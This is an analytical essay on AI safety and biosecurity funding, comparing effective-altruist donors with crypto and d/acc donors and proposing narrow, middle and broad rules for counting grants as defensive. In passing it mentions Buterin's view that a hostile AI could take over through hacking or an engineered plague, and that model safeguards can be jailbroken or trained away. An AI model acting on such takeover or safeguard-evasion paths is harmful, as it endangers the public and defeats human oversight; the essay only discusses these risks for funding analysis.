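Ruairí Donnelly, one of Bankman-Fried's first employees, worked at Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff in 2019. That year he also co-founded a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The nonprofit, which has outlasted FTX, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic.

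The origin of the charity's money is fairly well documented. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that FTX let early employees buy its digital coin, FTT, for 5 cents shortly before launch. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary in FTT, or 11.2 million coins, and had FTX send them straight to the charity. Public trading opened weeks later at $1. The charity made millions of dollars by selling FTT, according to its financial statements and people familiar with the matter.

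Donnelly's lawyer disputes any suggestion that this was FTX's money. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from the lawyer's firm, he says the coins were unpaid wages and that nobody has accused his client of misconduct. Who owned the coins matters to FTX's creditors, but it doesn't change the classification, because the lawyer confirms that Donnelly donated FTT.

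The amount the coins raised is less certain. CryptoPotato, which also relies on the *Journal*, reports that they produced most of the charity's wealth. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* puts the proceeds at $150 million, with $30 million stuck on the bankrupt exchange, but also says the charity sold the coins for $1 each. These figures conflict, because 11.2 million coins at $1 each would raise only $11.2 million, and reaching $150 million takes an average price of more than $13. The charity must have kept many of its coins until the price was much higher, or the $150 million includes something else.

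The size of the charity's assets also suggests crypto wealth. An earlier version of its EA Forum page lists them at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets it couldn't easily sell. They were around $200 million by July 2022, after cryptocurrency prices had collapsed.

It is fair to class Macroscopic as crypto-derived, but the source of its money is changing in the same way as Tallinn's. It invested in Anthropic's first two large rounds, and those shares may now be worth more than everything it made from FTT. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also bought shares in the first round, and Bankman-Fried led the second. Four funders with separate rows in Manifund's table (Coefficient Giving, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences) therefore either owned part of Anthropic or have a major donor who did. If those shares pay for a growing part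 of their grants, it will matter less whether the original fortune came from Facebook, Skype or crypto.

Macroscopic's stated aim is plainly effective-altruist. According to ABI, it promoted research in both effective altruism and AI in its early years. One of its early commitments was $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2021.

EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists around $30 million in grants by the organization in 2025. Manifund gives the same figure for AI safety alone, but Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, so the AI safety part could be somewhat lower. For 2026, Macroscopic writes on its grants page that it plans to "give up to $100m", whereas Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a nonprofit job site, describes up to $100 million a year in "grants and investments", including animal welfare. The $100 million in Manifund's table is therefore a ceiling for AI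 safety grants. If a third went to investments and animal welfare, AI safety grants would total $67 million.

### The Navigation Fund's missing $20 million a year

Jed McCaleb co-founded the cryptocurrency companies Ripple and Stellar. His Navigation Fund once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, but it is not giving that much. Counting the announced amount by mistake would increase the crypto side by 43% if added to FLI's $46.2 million in 2025, compared with 5% if added to Coefficient Giving's $409 million.

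McCaleb may have contributed to AI safety through Astera, a science nonprofit he also co-founded. According to Manifund, Astera's main AI safety project is the research group Simplex. The Bulletin gives no amount for this. The Navigation Fund itself is best listed as "none confirmed" until it or a recipient reports a grant.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses a method similar to SFF's. He expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round, but the latest estimate is about $45 million. Lightcone Commons is unconnected to the Lightcone Foundation, which holds what remains of FLI's crypto gift.

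The launch post gave a tentative list of contributors, and almost every one of them has money in another part of a typical funding table:

| Contributor | Tentative amount | Where else the money could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m | His own list of donations |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5m | Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving |
| Two anonymous donors | over $5m | Unknown |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2m | Its own accounts, and those of its donors |
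| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2m | Its own accounts |
| Two named individuals | about $0.3m | Probably nowhere |
| Not on the list | about $21m | Unknown |
| Expected total | about $45m | |

Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders also giving $10 million, a condition the other amounts in the table would meet. Lightcone has since removed most of the individual amounts from its website, which no longer mentions the anonymous donors. Some of the missing $21 million probably came from donors already on the list who gave more than they first planned.

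This makes it impossible to divide the round between the two groups. If only Tallinn counts as a crypto donor, the crypto share is $10 million, or 22%. If the anonymous donors and whoever gave the missing $21 million also made their money in crypto, it is about $36 million, or 80%. Neither extreme is likely, and the only sensible treatment is to credit Tallinn and Moskovitz with their own gifts and list the rest separately.

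Later years also carry a smaller risk of double counting, because Lightcone Commons lets invited grantmakers pay a project immediately and get the money back from the next round's award to the same project. A database that recorded both the quick grant and the full award would count that money twice.

### How many dollars change sides in 2025

The donors who matter most for this question can be placed by both rules:

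| Donor | Amount in 2025 | Source of wealth | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | up to $409m | Mainly Facebook | Effective altruism |
| FLI | $46.2m | Crypto (Buterin's 2021 gift) | Reducing AI risk, not d/acc |
| Tallinn, through SFF | $35m | Skype, then crypto and AI company shares | Close to effective altruism |
| Macroscopic | about $30m | Crypto, then AI company shares | Effective altruism |
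| Navigation Fund | none confirmed | Crypto | Unclear |
| FTX Future Fund | closed in 2022 | Crypto | Effective altruism |
| Lightcone Commons | started in 2026 | Mixed | Mixed |

Tallinn and Macroscopic together gave about $65 million, which could count in either group. If both count as effective-altruist because of their aims, the EA donors in the table gave $474 million, about ten times FLI's $46.2 million. If both count as crypto donors because of the source of their wealth, the EA total falls to $409 million and the crypto total rises to $111 million, a ratio of less than four to one. If only Macroscopic, whose crypto origin is clearer than Tallinn's, counts as a crypto donor, the ratio is about six to one.

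The result doesn't depend much on the details of SFF's accounting. Using only the $29 million that SFF recommended for AI in 2025 would leave the lowest ratio at just under four to one. The choice of which group to count Tallinn in affects the result more than any likely error in either donor's figures.

All of these ratios count FLI as crypto funding, which is correct only when comparing funding by source. If the funding is sorted strictly by stated aim, none of the AI safety money in the table came from a d/acc donor in 2025.

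## Deciding which grants are defensive

Sorting grants by use should favour d/acc donors, because Buterin's funds pay for vaccines and clean air, while most EA money in AI goes to research and policy. It also takes the most judgement, because funders disagree about what counts as defensive.

Two grants to SecureBio show why it is hard to decide which grants are defensive. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave SecureBio $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, its project for detecting new pathogens, and $37,000 under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". According to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, the smaller grant paid for a study of how well a group of experts does on SecureBio's virology test, so that people could compare AI models with a team as well as with individual virologists. The observatory is defensive on most definitions because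 it gives early warning of pandemics. The study is harder to classify, since it protects nobody directly, but a government might use the results to recognize that a model has become dangerous.

Without a written rule, two sensible people could code the exam differently, and neither could prove the other wrong. One person working alone might also code similar grants differently from week to week, or favor a funder they like. A written rule lets someone else repeat the count and see which decisions change the total.

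A funder's own labels describe how it organises its staff, so using them to save work can misclassify grants. Open Philanthropy listed a $100,000 grant to expand H5N1 bird flu testing at Stanford under "Scientific Research", so a search of its biosecurity grants would miss it. It listed a $2.32 million grant for Global Shield, which campaigns on global catastrophic risks in general, under AI.

### A narrow, a middle and a broad rule

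Three rules cover most of what people seem to mean by "defensive":

- The narrow rule counts tools that protect people directly without restricting AI developers, such as far-UVC lamps, masks, vaccines and hardware that is difficult to hack.
- The middle rule adds pathogen detection, cyber-defence and the protection of model weights, which are the numbers an AI model learns in training and which a thief would need in order to run a copy.
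- The broad rule adds alignment research, tests of what AI models can do, and governance work intended to lower the risk of a catastrophe.

All three rules need a limit on the kind of threat they cover. Otherwise they would count mosquito nets, which protect people without restricting AI developers. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on malaria, and including that money would make it a very large funder of defensive technology, even though the spending has nothing to do with d/acc. The rules therefore apply only to work against pandemics, deliberate attacks and harm from advanced AI.

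The narrow rule is the easiest to apply, since a coder can usually recognise a lamp or a vaccine without a theory of AI politics. It is also close to Buterin's instruction to favour defence without giving central authorities more power. But it separates things that only work together. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a city in 2042 where wastewater monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks and air testers tell people when to put on masks. The narrow rule would count the masks but not the monitoring. The air tester is also hard to classify, because it detects a virus but its owner uses it for personal protection.

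*The four pillars*, an essay on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity plan, argues that protection can depend on detection. Masks help only if people wear them, and people may see no reason to if a virus spreads for years before causing severe symptoms, as HIV did. The essay also argues that detection should favour the defender in the long run, since an AI tool good enough to disguise a dangerous pathogen should be good enough to recognise one.

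The middle rule keeps detection and protection together, and it covers two of the ways Buterin thinks a hostile AI could take over, hacking and an engineered plague. It works least well for grants to secure a company's model weights, which can be defensive without supporting decentralisation, the other half of d/acc. Securing weights is defensive because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But it also helps a few companies keep sole control of powerful models, and Buterin wants technology that works without assuming "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

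The case for the broad rule is that preventing an attack that a misaligned AI might make protects people at least as well as helping them survive it. The middle rule also excludes some governance work that fits d/acc. Buterin calls liability rules a "d/acc-friendly style of regulation", and suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals, laboratories and computing companies a strong reason to improve their security. A campaign for such a law would count only under the broad rule.

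However, the broad rule excludes almost nothing an AI safety funder does. It counts work on decentralised defence together with campaigns for the strong central controls that d/acc is meant to avoid. It is a reasonable definition of "work that reduces catastrophic risk", but it doesn't measure how much money goes to work that d/acc donors want and other donors neglect.

### Ten grants under the three rules

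The table applies the rules to ten grants from four funders. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish the amounts for most of them. The figure for computing power at Berkeley comes from Open Philanthropy's wider list, and the $2.5 million figure for Balvi's grant to RaDVaC comes from press reports.

| Grant | Funder | Amount | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
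| Far-UVC study, University of Pretoria | Open Philanthropy | $0.75m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RaDVaC, open-source vaccines | Balvi | $2.50m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory, SecureBio | Open Philanthropy | $3.43m | No | Yes | Yes |
| SecureDNA, screening of DNA orders | SFF | $1.50m | No | Disputed | Yes |
| SecureBio, general support | SFF | $0.75m | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Council on Strategic Risks, biosecurity fellowships and policy | Open Philanthropy | $6.53m | No | No | Yes |
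| Compute for AI safety research, UC Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $2.59m | No | No | Yes |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | FLI | $1.95m | No | No | Yes |
| METR, tests of AI models | SFF | $0.55m | No | No | Yes |
| MIRI, AI research and advocacy | SFF | $1.61m | No | No | Yes |
| Total counted as defensive | | $22.2m | $3.3m | $6.7m to $8.9m | $22.2m |

The defensive share is 15% under the narrow rule, 30% to 40% under the middle rule and 100% under the broad one. These ten grants are examples chosen to include difficult cases, so the percentages don't measure how much of the four funders' overall giving is defensive. The choice of rule can change the share more than any disagreement over a single grant.

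A biosecurity grant can still fail the middle rule. The largest grant in the table, to the Council on Strategic Risks, fails because it pays for fellowships, policy work and general running costs rather than tools such as detectors or vaccines. Better policy might still protect many people. The broad rule includes MIRI, even though its call for a global halt is very different from anything Buterin proposes.

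The IASEAI amount comes from the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). The institute has an almost identical page for an earlier grant of $1.85 million, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), so a compiler could easily confuse the two grants or count them as one. Both grants are for general support of an organisation that does policy, research and community building, so they count only under the broad rule.

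The Future of Life Institute's other grants for 2025 show that the broad rule is also unclear in some cases. The institute supported digital content by HITRECORD, a film and television company, to help the public understand AI risks, and a project on AI and the family. A coder could count these as governance work because public opinion affects policy, or leave them out because they don't test, align or regulate anything. The rule should state whether grants like these count.

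### Buterin and Aguirre on safeguards

SecureDNA is "disputed" under the middle rule partly because Buterin has criticised this general approach. In a post on 13 March 2026, which Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes at length, he distanced himself from FLI. He wrote that he had expected FLI to be able to sell only $10 million to $25 million of the coins he gave it, a small fraction of what it raised. He thought FLI had since moved from a broad plan for reducing existential risks to large-scale political and cultural campaigning.

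Buterin objected more specifically to FLI's main approach to biosecurity, which he described as putting guards into AI models and DNA synthesis machines so that they refuse to make dangerous things. He called this "a very fragile solution". People can jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its guards) or remove the guards with further training. Buterin fears that after the guards fail, someone who depends entirely on them might next want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one trusted company dominate the world.

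In the same exchange, FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre named secure chips and formal verification as shared ground. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of bugs. Buterin had already praised both in *d/acc*. He also welcomed a declaration on "pro-human" AI that FLI supports, because the declaration opposes concentrated power.

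The two men could therefore agree about a grant for formally verified software and disagree about one for screening DNA orders, although both grants are meant to prevent catastrophes. This affects how to classify grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which in 2025 gave $1.5 million to SecureDNA, $754,000 to SecureBio and $60,000 to Panoplia Laboratories, another biosecurity group.

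Buterin's criticism doesn't settle how to code SecureDNA. A project can be defensive even if a skilled attacker could get around it, and it isn't practical for a coder to predict whether each project would work. A better objection is that screening depends on gatekeepers who can refuse an order, whereas a mask or lamp protects people whoever is in charge. But Buterin mainly objects to relying on gatekeepers alone, and he might accept screening as one layer among several. Because the rule doesn't give an answer, it is more honest to count the grant both ways and publish both totals.

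### Other hard cases

Secure chips are less clearly shared ground when a coder considers their purpose. A tamper-resistant chip can protect a hospital's records from hackers, and that use would count under the narrow rule. Buterin's proposed emergency switch for industrial AI hardware also relies on a trusted chip, which would shut down the hardware unless three major international bodies signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover all devices, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or an army.

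That chip would restrict AI developers, so it fails the narrow rule and probably belongs with governance under the broad one. But much of the engineering could be the same in both cases. FLI's payment to Mithril Security for "compute security" could be for either kind of work. A coder would need the contract or a description from the company to decide, and if neither is available, the payment belongs in an "unclear" column.

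General support raises a different problem because the recipient decides how to spend it. SecureBio also tests AI models, so only part of its $754,000 from SFF should count under the middle rule. A coder could classify the whole grant by the recipient's main activity or divide it in proportion to the recipient's budget. Dividing it is more accurate but requires a budget broken down by project, which small organisations rarely publish. The same problem applies to Open Philanthropy's $4 million in general support for SecureBio, which is larger than its grant for the Nucleic Acid Observatory.

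The limit on which threats count is hard to apply to vaccines for ordinary diseases. PopVax, an Indian company with ties to both groups of donors, plans trials of vaccines against hepatitis C, tuberculosis, Strep A and malaria, which together kill 2.4 million people a year. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that PopVax's founder thanked Balvi and the Gates Foundation for their support, and apparently Coefficient Giving too. Buterin praised the company's open-source approach, which lets manufacturers anywhere copy and change the formula. But none of the four diseases is a new pandemic or a weapon. If a coder counts PopVax as defensive because Balvi funds it, the coder must also count Coefficient Giving's grants for malaria vaccines.

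None of the three rules covers forecasting. Buterin includes "info-defence" in d/acc, meaning tools that help people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them, and prediction markets are one of his favourite examples. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $10.08 million. The institute studies forecasting and doesn't run a market, so the connection is loose, but a coder who added info-defence to the middle rule would have to decide whether to count the grant, which is four times the size of Balvi's grant to RaDVaC.

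### Coefficient Giving's biosecurity money

Most AI safety totals, including Manifund's $409 million, leave out Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, which came to $65 million in 2025. The omission is growing, since Coefficient Giving said in its spring 2026 call for proposals that it expected to direct more than $100 million to the field that year.

Leaving biosecurity out makes sense in a list of AI safety funders. It doesn't when the other side of the comparison includes Balvi, whose grants are nearly all biosecurity. Suppose Balvi gave $40 million in 2025, the low end of its estimated average. If donors are sorted by the source of their wealth, the crypto side then consists of FLI's $46.2 million, with or without Balvi's $40 million:

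| Where biosecurity is included | Coefficient Giving | FLI and Balvi | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $409m | $46m | 8.9 to 1 |
| Both sides | $474m | $86m | 5.5 to 1 |
| Crypto side only | $409m | $86m | 4.7 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving's side only | $474m | $46m | 10.3 to 1 |

Biosecurity grants can reasonably be counted on both sides or on neither, though the two comparisons measure different things. Counting them on only one side can move the ratio between the funding totals from below 5 to above 10 with no change in actual funding.

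Manifund's table has a milder version of this problem. Its 2026 estimate for the OpenAI Foundation covers the whole AI resilience programme, including biosecurity. The row for Coefficient Giving uses a narrower definition, so the foundation looks larger by comparison than it should.

Not all of the $65 million is defensive technology, though. Coefficient Giving's plan, as *The four pillars* describes it, fits d/acc surprisingly well, and its measures don't require anyone to obey a central authority. The pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection, and medical treatments that can be produced quickly. The essay favours reusable rubber masks that filter out at least 99% of particles, cost under $50 and last over ten years in storage. It also discusses far-UVC lamps and ways for people to turn household insulation and furnace fans into emergency air filters.

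The grants have been more varied than the plan. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* invites projects on clean air and protective equipment together with projects on safeguards and governance. Open Philanthropy's list includes 24 grants under its biosecurity heading from roughly 2023 to 2025, worth $32.1 million. Coding them by title, with some knowledge of the recipients, gives this breakdown:

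| What the grants pay for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protective tools, drugs and air disinfection | $5.4m | 17% |
| Pathogen detection | $4.0m | 12% |
| General support for SecureBio | $4.0m | 12% |
| Policy, fellowships and meetings | $17.9m | 56% |
| Unclear from the title | $0.7m | 2% |

If the 2025 grants had the same mix, about $11 million of the $65 million would pass the narrow rule. The middle rule also counts detection, which would bring the total to $19 million, or $27 million with all of SecureBio's general support. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and a few large grants for masks or air disinfection could easily have raised the share in 2025.

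The mix could also change quickly. *The four pillars* estimates that a stockpile of 30 million masks for essential American workers would cost up to $500 million. If Coefficient Giving paid for a tenth of that in one year, the $50 million would match the high end of Balvi's estimated annual average.

### The break-even point

Suppose d/acc donors give $40 million a year, all of it defensive. Coefficient Giving would match them once $40 million of its own grants counted as defensive. That is about 10% of its $409 million in AI grants (40 ÷ 409 = 9.8%), before counting any biosecurity money. Including biosecurity lowers the share that has to come from AI grants:

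| Biosecurity grants counted | Defensive amount | Still needed from AI grants | Share of the $409m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40m | 10% |
| Narrow rule | $11m | $29m | 7% |
| Middle rule | $19m to $27m | $13m to $21m | 3% to 5% |
| All of them | $65m | None | 0% |

Under the narrow rule, Coefficient Giving probably falls short. It would need $29 million a year in AI grants for things like secure hardware, and its listed AI grants are mostly for research, training and policy. Under the middle rule, the two sides may be close. Coefficient Giving describes its AI work as including "security" but doesn't publish a separate amount for it. It could plausibly give $13 million to $21 million for cyber-defence and protecting model weights. Under the broad rule, Coefficient Giving clearly gives more, because most of the $409 million counts.

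The calculation favors d/acc donors because it assumes that all of their $40 million passes whichever rule is applied to Coefficient Giving, which is unlikely. About half of the money in Balvi's grants reported by March 2023 went to the University of California San Diego for an institute that studies airborne microbes. This is basic research, which may lead to better protection later but isn't a protective tool. Balvi also funds research on long Covid. If only half of the $40 million passed the narrow rule, Coefficient Giving would need to match $20 million. Its biosecurity grants would supply $11 million, and the remaining $9 million is about 2% of its AI grants.

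### Testing a coding scheme

With results this close, a few coding decisions could change which side comes out ahead. The usual test is to have two people code the same grants independently and measure how often they agree. They should first practise on one set of grants and improve the wording of the rule, then do the real test on grants they haven't discussed. Hiding the funder's name also helps, because a coder who knows that a grant came from Balvi may be more likely to see it as defensive.

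Simple agreement can be misleading because people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agree no more often than chance would predict.

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, apply the middle rule to the ten grants in the earlier table. Ana counts only the far-UVC study, RaDVaC and the Nucleic Acid Observatory as defensive. Ben counts those three plus SecureDNA and SecureBio's general support. They agree on eight of the ten grants, so observed agreement is 0.8.

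Ana said yes to 30% of the grants and Ben to 50%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5) and both would have said no 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), for an expected agreement of 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. People often call that moderate agreement, though ten grants are far too few for a reliable figure.

The correction for chance matters most when defensive grants are rare. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark five of 100 grants as defensive but choose completely different ones. They still have 90% agreement because both rejected the same 90 grants, even though they have no common idea of what a defensive grant is. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

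Kappa weights every grant equally, but this comparison is about dollars. A disagreement over Resolution's $160 million grant would matter more than disagreements over a hundred small fellowships. The coders should also publish each coder's dollar total and discuss the largest grants individually. In the ten-grant example, Ana's total is $6.7 million and Ben's is $8.9 million, about a third higher.

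Published attempts at this kind of coding are less thorough. For *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, one person coded 89 recipients from their websites and put biosecurity at 7% of the money, or about $2.5 million. That figure looks about right, since the grants to SecureDNA, SecureBio and Panoplia come to $2.3 million. But biosecurity grants are much easier to identify than "defensive" ones, and no second coder checked the rest of the coding.

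Manifund's Trace database covers far more grants, but an AI system assigned most of its subject tags. Nobody has published a test of these tags against careful human coding, so users can't tell how often they are wrong or in which direction. The tags also describe subjects such as AI or biosecurity rather than whether a grant is defensive, so someone would have to code the grants again to find the defensive ones.

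Even an accurate system can produce an inaccurate total for a rare category. Suppose 50 grants out of 1,000 are defensive, and the system labels 95% of defensive grants and 95% of other grants correctly. It would find about 48 of the 50 defensive grants but also wrongly tag about 48 of the other 950 as defensive. The database would list roughly 96 defensive grants, half of them mistakes.

To check the system's tags, two people would need to code a random sample of grants by hand, including some that the system didn't tag as defensive, and compare their answers with the tags. Running the system twice wouldn't be enough, because it could make the same mistakes both times. The two people should also check every very large grant, since mistagging one could outweigh all the errors on smaller grants.

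## Estimating giving that is never published

People can code only the grants they can find, and some AI safety money never appears on a public list, including one yearly sum larger than everything FLI spent in 2025. Most of the unpublished money that outsiders can estimate comes through advisers and pooled funds close to effective altruism, so leaving it out makes crypto's share of funding look larger than it is. But crypto donors can hide gifts more thoroughly, and the gifts that outsiders can't estimate may still be large.

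### Where the hidden money is

Funders sometimes leave sensitive grants off their published lists, as Coefficient Giving does in rare cases. Advisers such as Longview Philanthropy run private funds and advise rich clients on grants that the clients may never announce. If donors are sorted by stated aim, this unpublished giving mainly adds to the EA total. Sorting by source of wealth is harder, because outsiders may not know whether an adviser's clients made their money in cryptocurrency.

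Donor-advised funds can hide gifts from both d/acc and crypto donors and effective-altruist donors. The donor gives money or shares to the charity that hosts the account, and usually takes the tax deduction that year. The host then owns the money, and the donor recommends grants from it later. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that these accounts have no annual payout requirement, so money deposited in 2025 might reach a laboratory in 2026, in 2040 or never. When the host makes the grant, its tax return lists the laboratory but not the donor.

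Outsiders can therefore overcount AI safety funding by including the deposit before any researcher has received money, or undercount it by missing the eventual grant because it appears under the name of a community foundation.

Anonymous gifts could belong to either group. The two unnamed donors on Lightcone Commons' launch list together offered over $5 million, and no public information connects them with crypto or Facebook. By contrast, outsiders know how staff at AI companies got their wealth, but seldom know where they donate it.

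| Hidden money | By stated aim | By source | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive grants left off lists | Mostly EA | Mostly Facebook | No reliable total |
| Advisers' and pooled private funds | Mostly EA | Unknown | Longview over $60m, AISTOF about $15m |
| Donor-advised funds | Either | Either | None |
| Anonymous gifts | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Gifts by AI company staff | Often EA | AI company shares | None |
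| Direct cryptocurrency gifts | Unknown | Crypto | None |

### Longview, Astralis and AISTOF

Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to those giving over $100,000. It publishes very little about what each fund spends. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, but Longview does not publish how much they received in total.

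Manifund found two figures for the money Longview as a whole directed in 2025. The first, from a job advertisement, was over $75 million across all causes. The second, from a staff member's post, was over $60 million, more than twice the 2024 figure. Manifund treats the second as the AI safety figure. If that is correct and both figures are accurate, about four-fifths of Longview's money went to AI safety.

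Adding $60 million to Coefficient Giving's $409 million would raise the EA total by 15%. That increase is probably slightly too high, because some of Longview's clients may publish their own grants, which someone compiling the total could already have counted under the client's name.

In its hiring materials, Longview set a target of $200 million for 2026, more than three times the 2025 figure. It has since taken that page down, and in a later job advertisement it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger". Longview may have removed the page because it had finished hiring, so the deletion doesn't show that it missed the target. But a deleted target is poor evidence of what anyone paid, and the true figure could be well below $200 million.

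The Astralis Foundation's figures also come from a job posting, dated August 2026, which survives on another company's job board. Astralis pools money from "well over a dozen donors" and funds AI safety work mainly in Asia and Europe. According to the posting, it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. It had "mobilized" more than $60 million so far in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year.

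Those numbers imply that Astralis went from about $1.7 million a month to at least $7.5 million a month. Some of that growth may come from the change of verb, because a foundation could say it had "mobilised" money that a donor had only promised. There is no figure for calendar 2025, but the first 18 months average $20 million a year, which is a fair guess if they cover most of that year. Jan Beckers, the German investor with his own AI safety fund, is quoted on Astralis's homepage. If he is also a donor, some of his money could be counted under both his fund and Astralis.

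AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is smaller and even harder to measure. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps with money from several donors. The fund says it has raised over $30 million and made more than 150 grants. Manifund's *Trace* estimates its giving at $47 million in total, including $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026.

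The database itemises only about $4.2 million, or 9%, of the $47 million. AISTOF's Manifund account lists 45 grants totalling $4.5 million for 2025 and 2026, so the itemised part probably consists almost entirely of these grants.

The other figures don't fit together well. AISTOF described itself as having raised only slightly more than $30 million, which is less than the $47 million it is estimated to have given away. Either it has raised much more since then or the estimate is too high. Grant sizes also cast doubt on the estimate. The 45 grants on the platform average about $100,000, so if AISTOF has made about 150 grants worth $47 million, the other 105 must average about $400,000. That is possible if the fund sends its largest grants by another route. The uncertainty matters little here, because even if the $15 million figure for 2025 were wrong by half, the error would be less than 2%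 of Coefficient Giving's total.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its founders and staff now have far more to give than any of these funds. Its seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion in March. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they were worth about $79 billion by October. At the $83 offer price they were worth $112 billion, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledged percentage did not change, and the increase came mainly from the share price.

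Nothing obliges the founders to pay. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. Sataua adds that the founders could give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, which would let them fulfill their entire pledges years before any working charity received the money.

The staff programme is more concrete. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares. The match therefore averages 2.3 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher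 rate.

| | Estimated value | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112bn at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable | Partly from about May 2027, all by November 2027 |
| Staff's pledged shares and the company match | $76bn at $95 a share | Plan documents set the match terms | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has already contributed the shares | No timetable |

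The dates depend on lockups, periods after a share sale when existing holders may not sell. The lockups could end earlier if Anthropic reports certain quarterly results sooner. Employees can't take back shares they have put in a donor-advised fund, so that part of the promise is binding. But they have committed the shares only to charity in general, and they can wait indefinitely before choosing a charity.

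Much less has been paid. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense connected with charity. A company can record the cost of donated shares long before anyone sells them and uses the money to pay a researcher's salary. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Some of them probably donated part of the proceeds, but there is no public total.

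The published figures for staff giving cover political donations. Transformer used federal records to count $401,250 from Anthropic employees to campaigns for four candidates. Charities, unlike campaigns, generally don't have to disclose their donors, so a staff member's multimillion-dollar gift to a laboratory is harder for outsiders to see than these fairly small contributions.

Anthropic's own commitments are separate from its employees' giving. In November it promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes, so charities had received 1% of the promised amount. Another $200 million is for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Neither sum is AI safety funding in the usual sense.

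The share sale doesn't affect the comparison for 2025 and probably has little effect for 2026, but it could change the comparison greatly from 2027. At the closing price on 23 November, the staff's pledged shares and the match were worth about $70 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety in a single year, the resulting $700 million would be well above Coefficient Giving's AI total for 2025 and about 15 times what FLI spent.

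It is uncertain whether even 1% will go there so quickly. Pollard describes anti-poverty and animal charities preparing for the same money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash expects this younger generation to give faster, but he runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff and benefits when they open accounts.

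Some AI safety groups refuse donations tied to AI companies. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund, although Transformer expected it to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving.

Much of the staff money would probably count as effective-altruist if giving were classified by stated aim. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February, over twice as many as from four rival companies combined, and several of the company's leaders have pledged 10% of their income to effective charities. However, sibling co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from the movement. If giving were classified by source, the staff money would need its own column because it comes from neither Facebook nor crypto.

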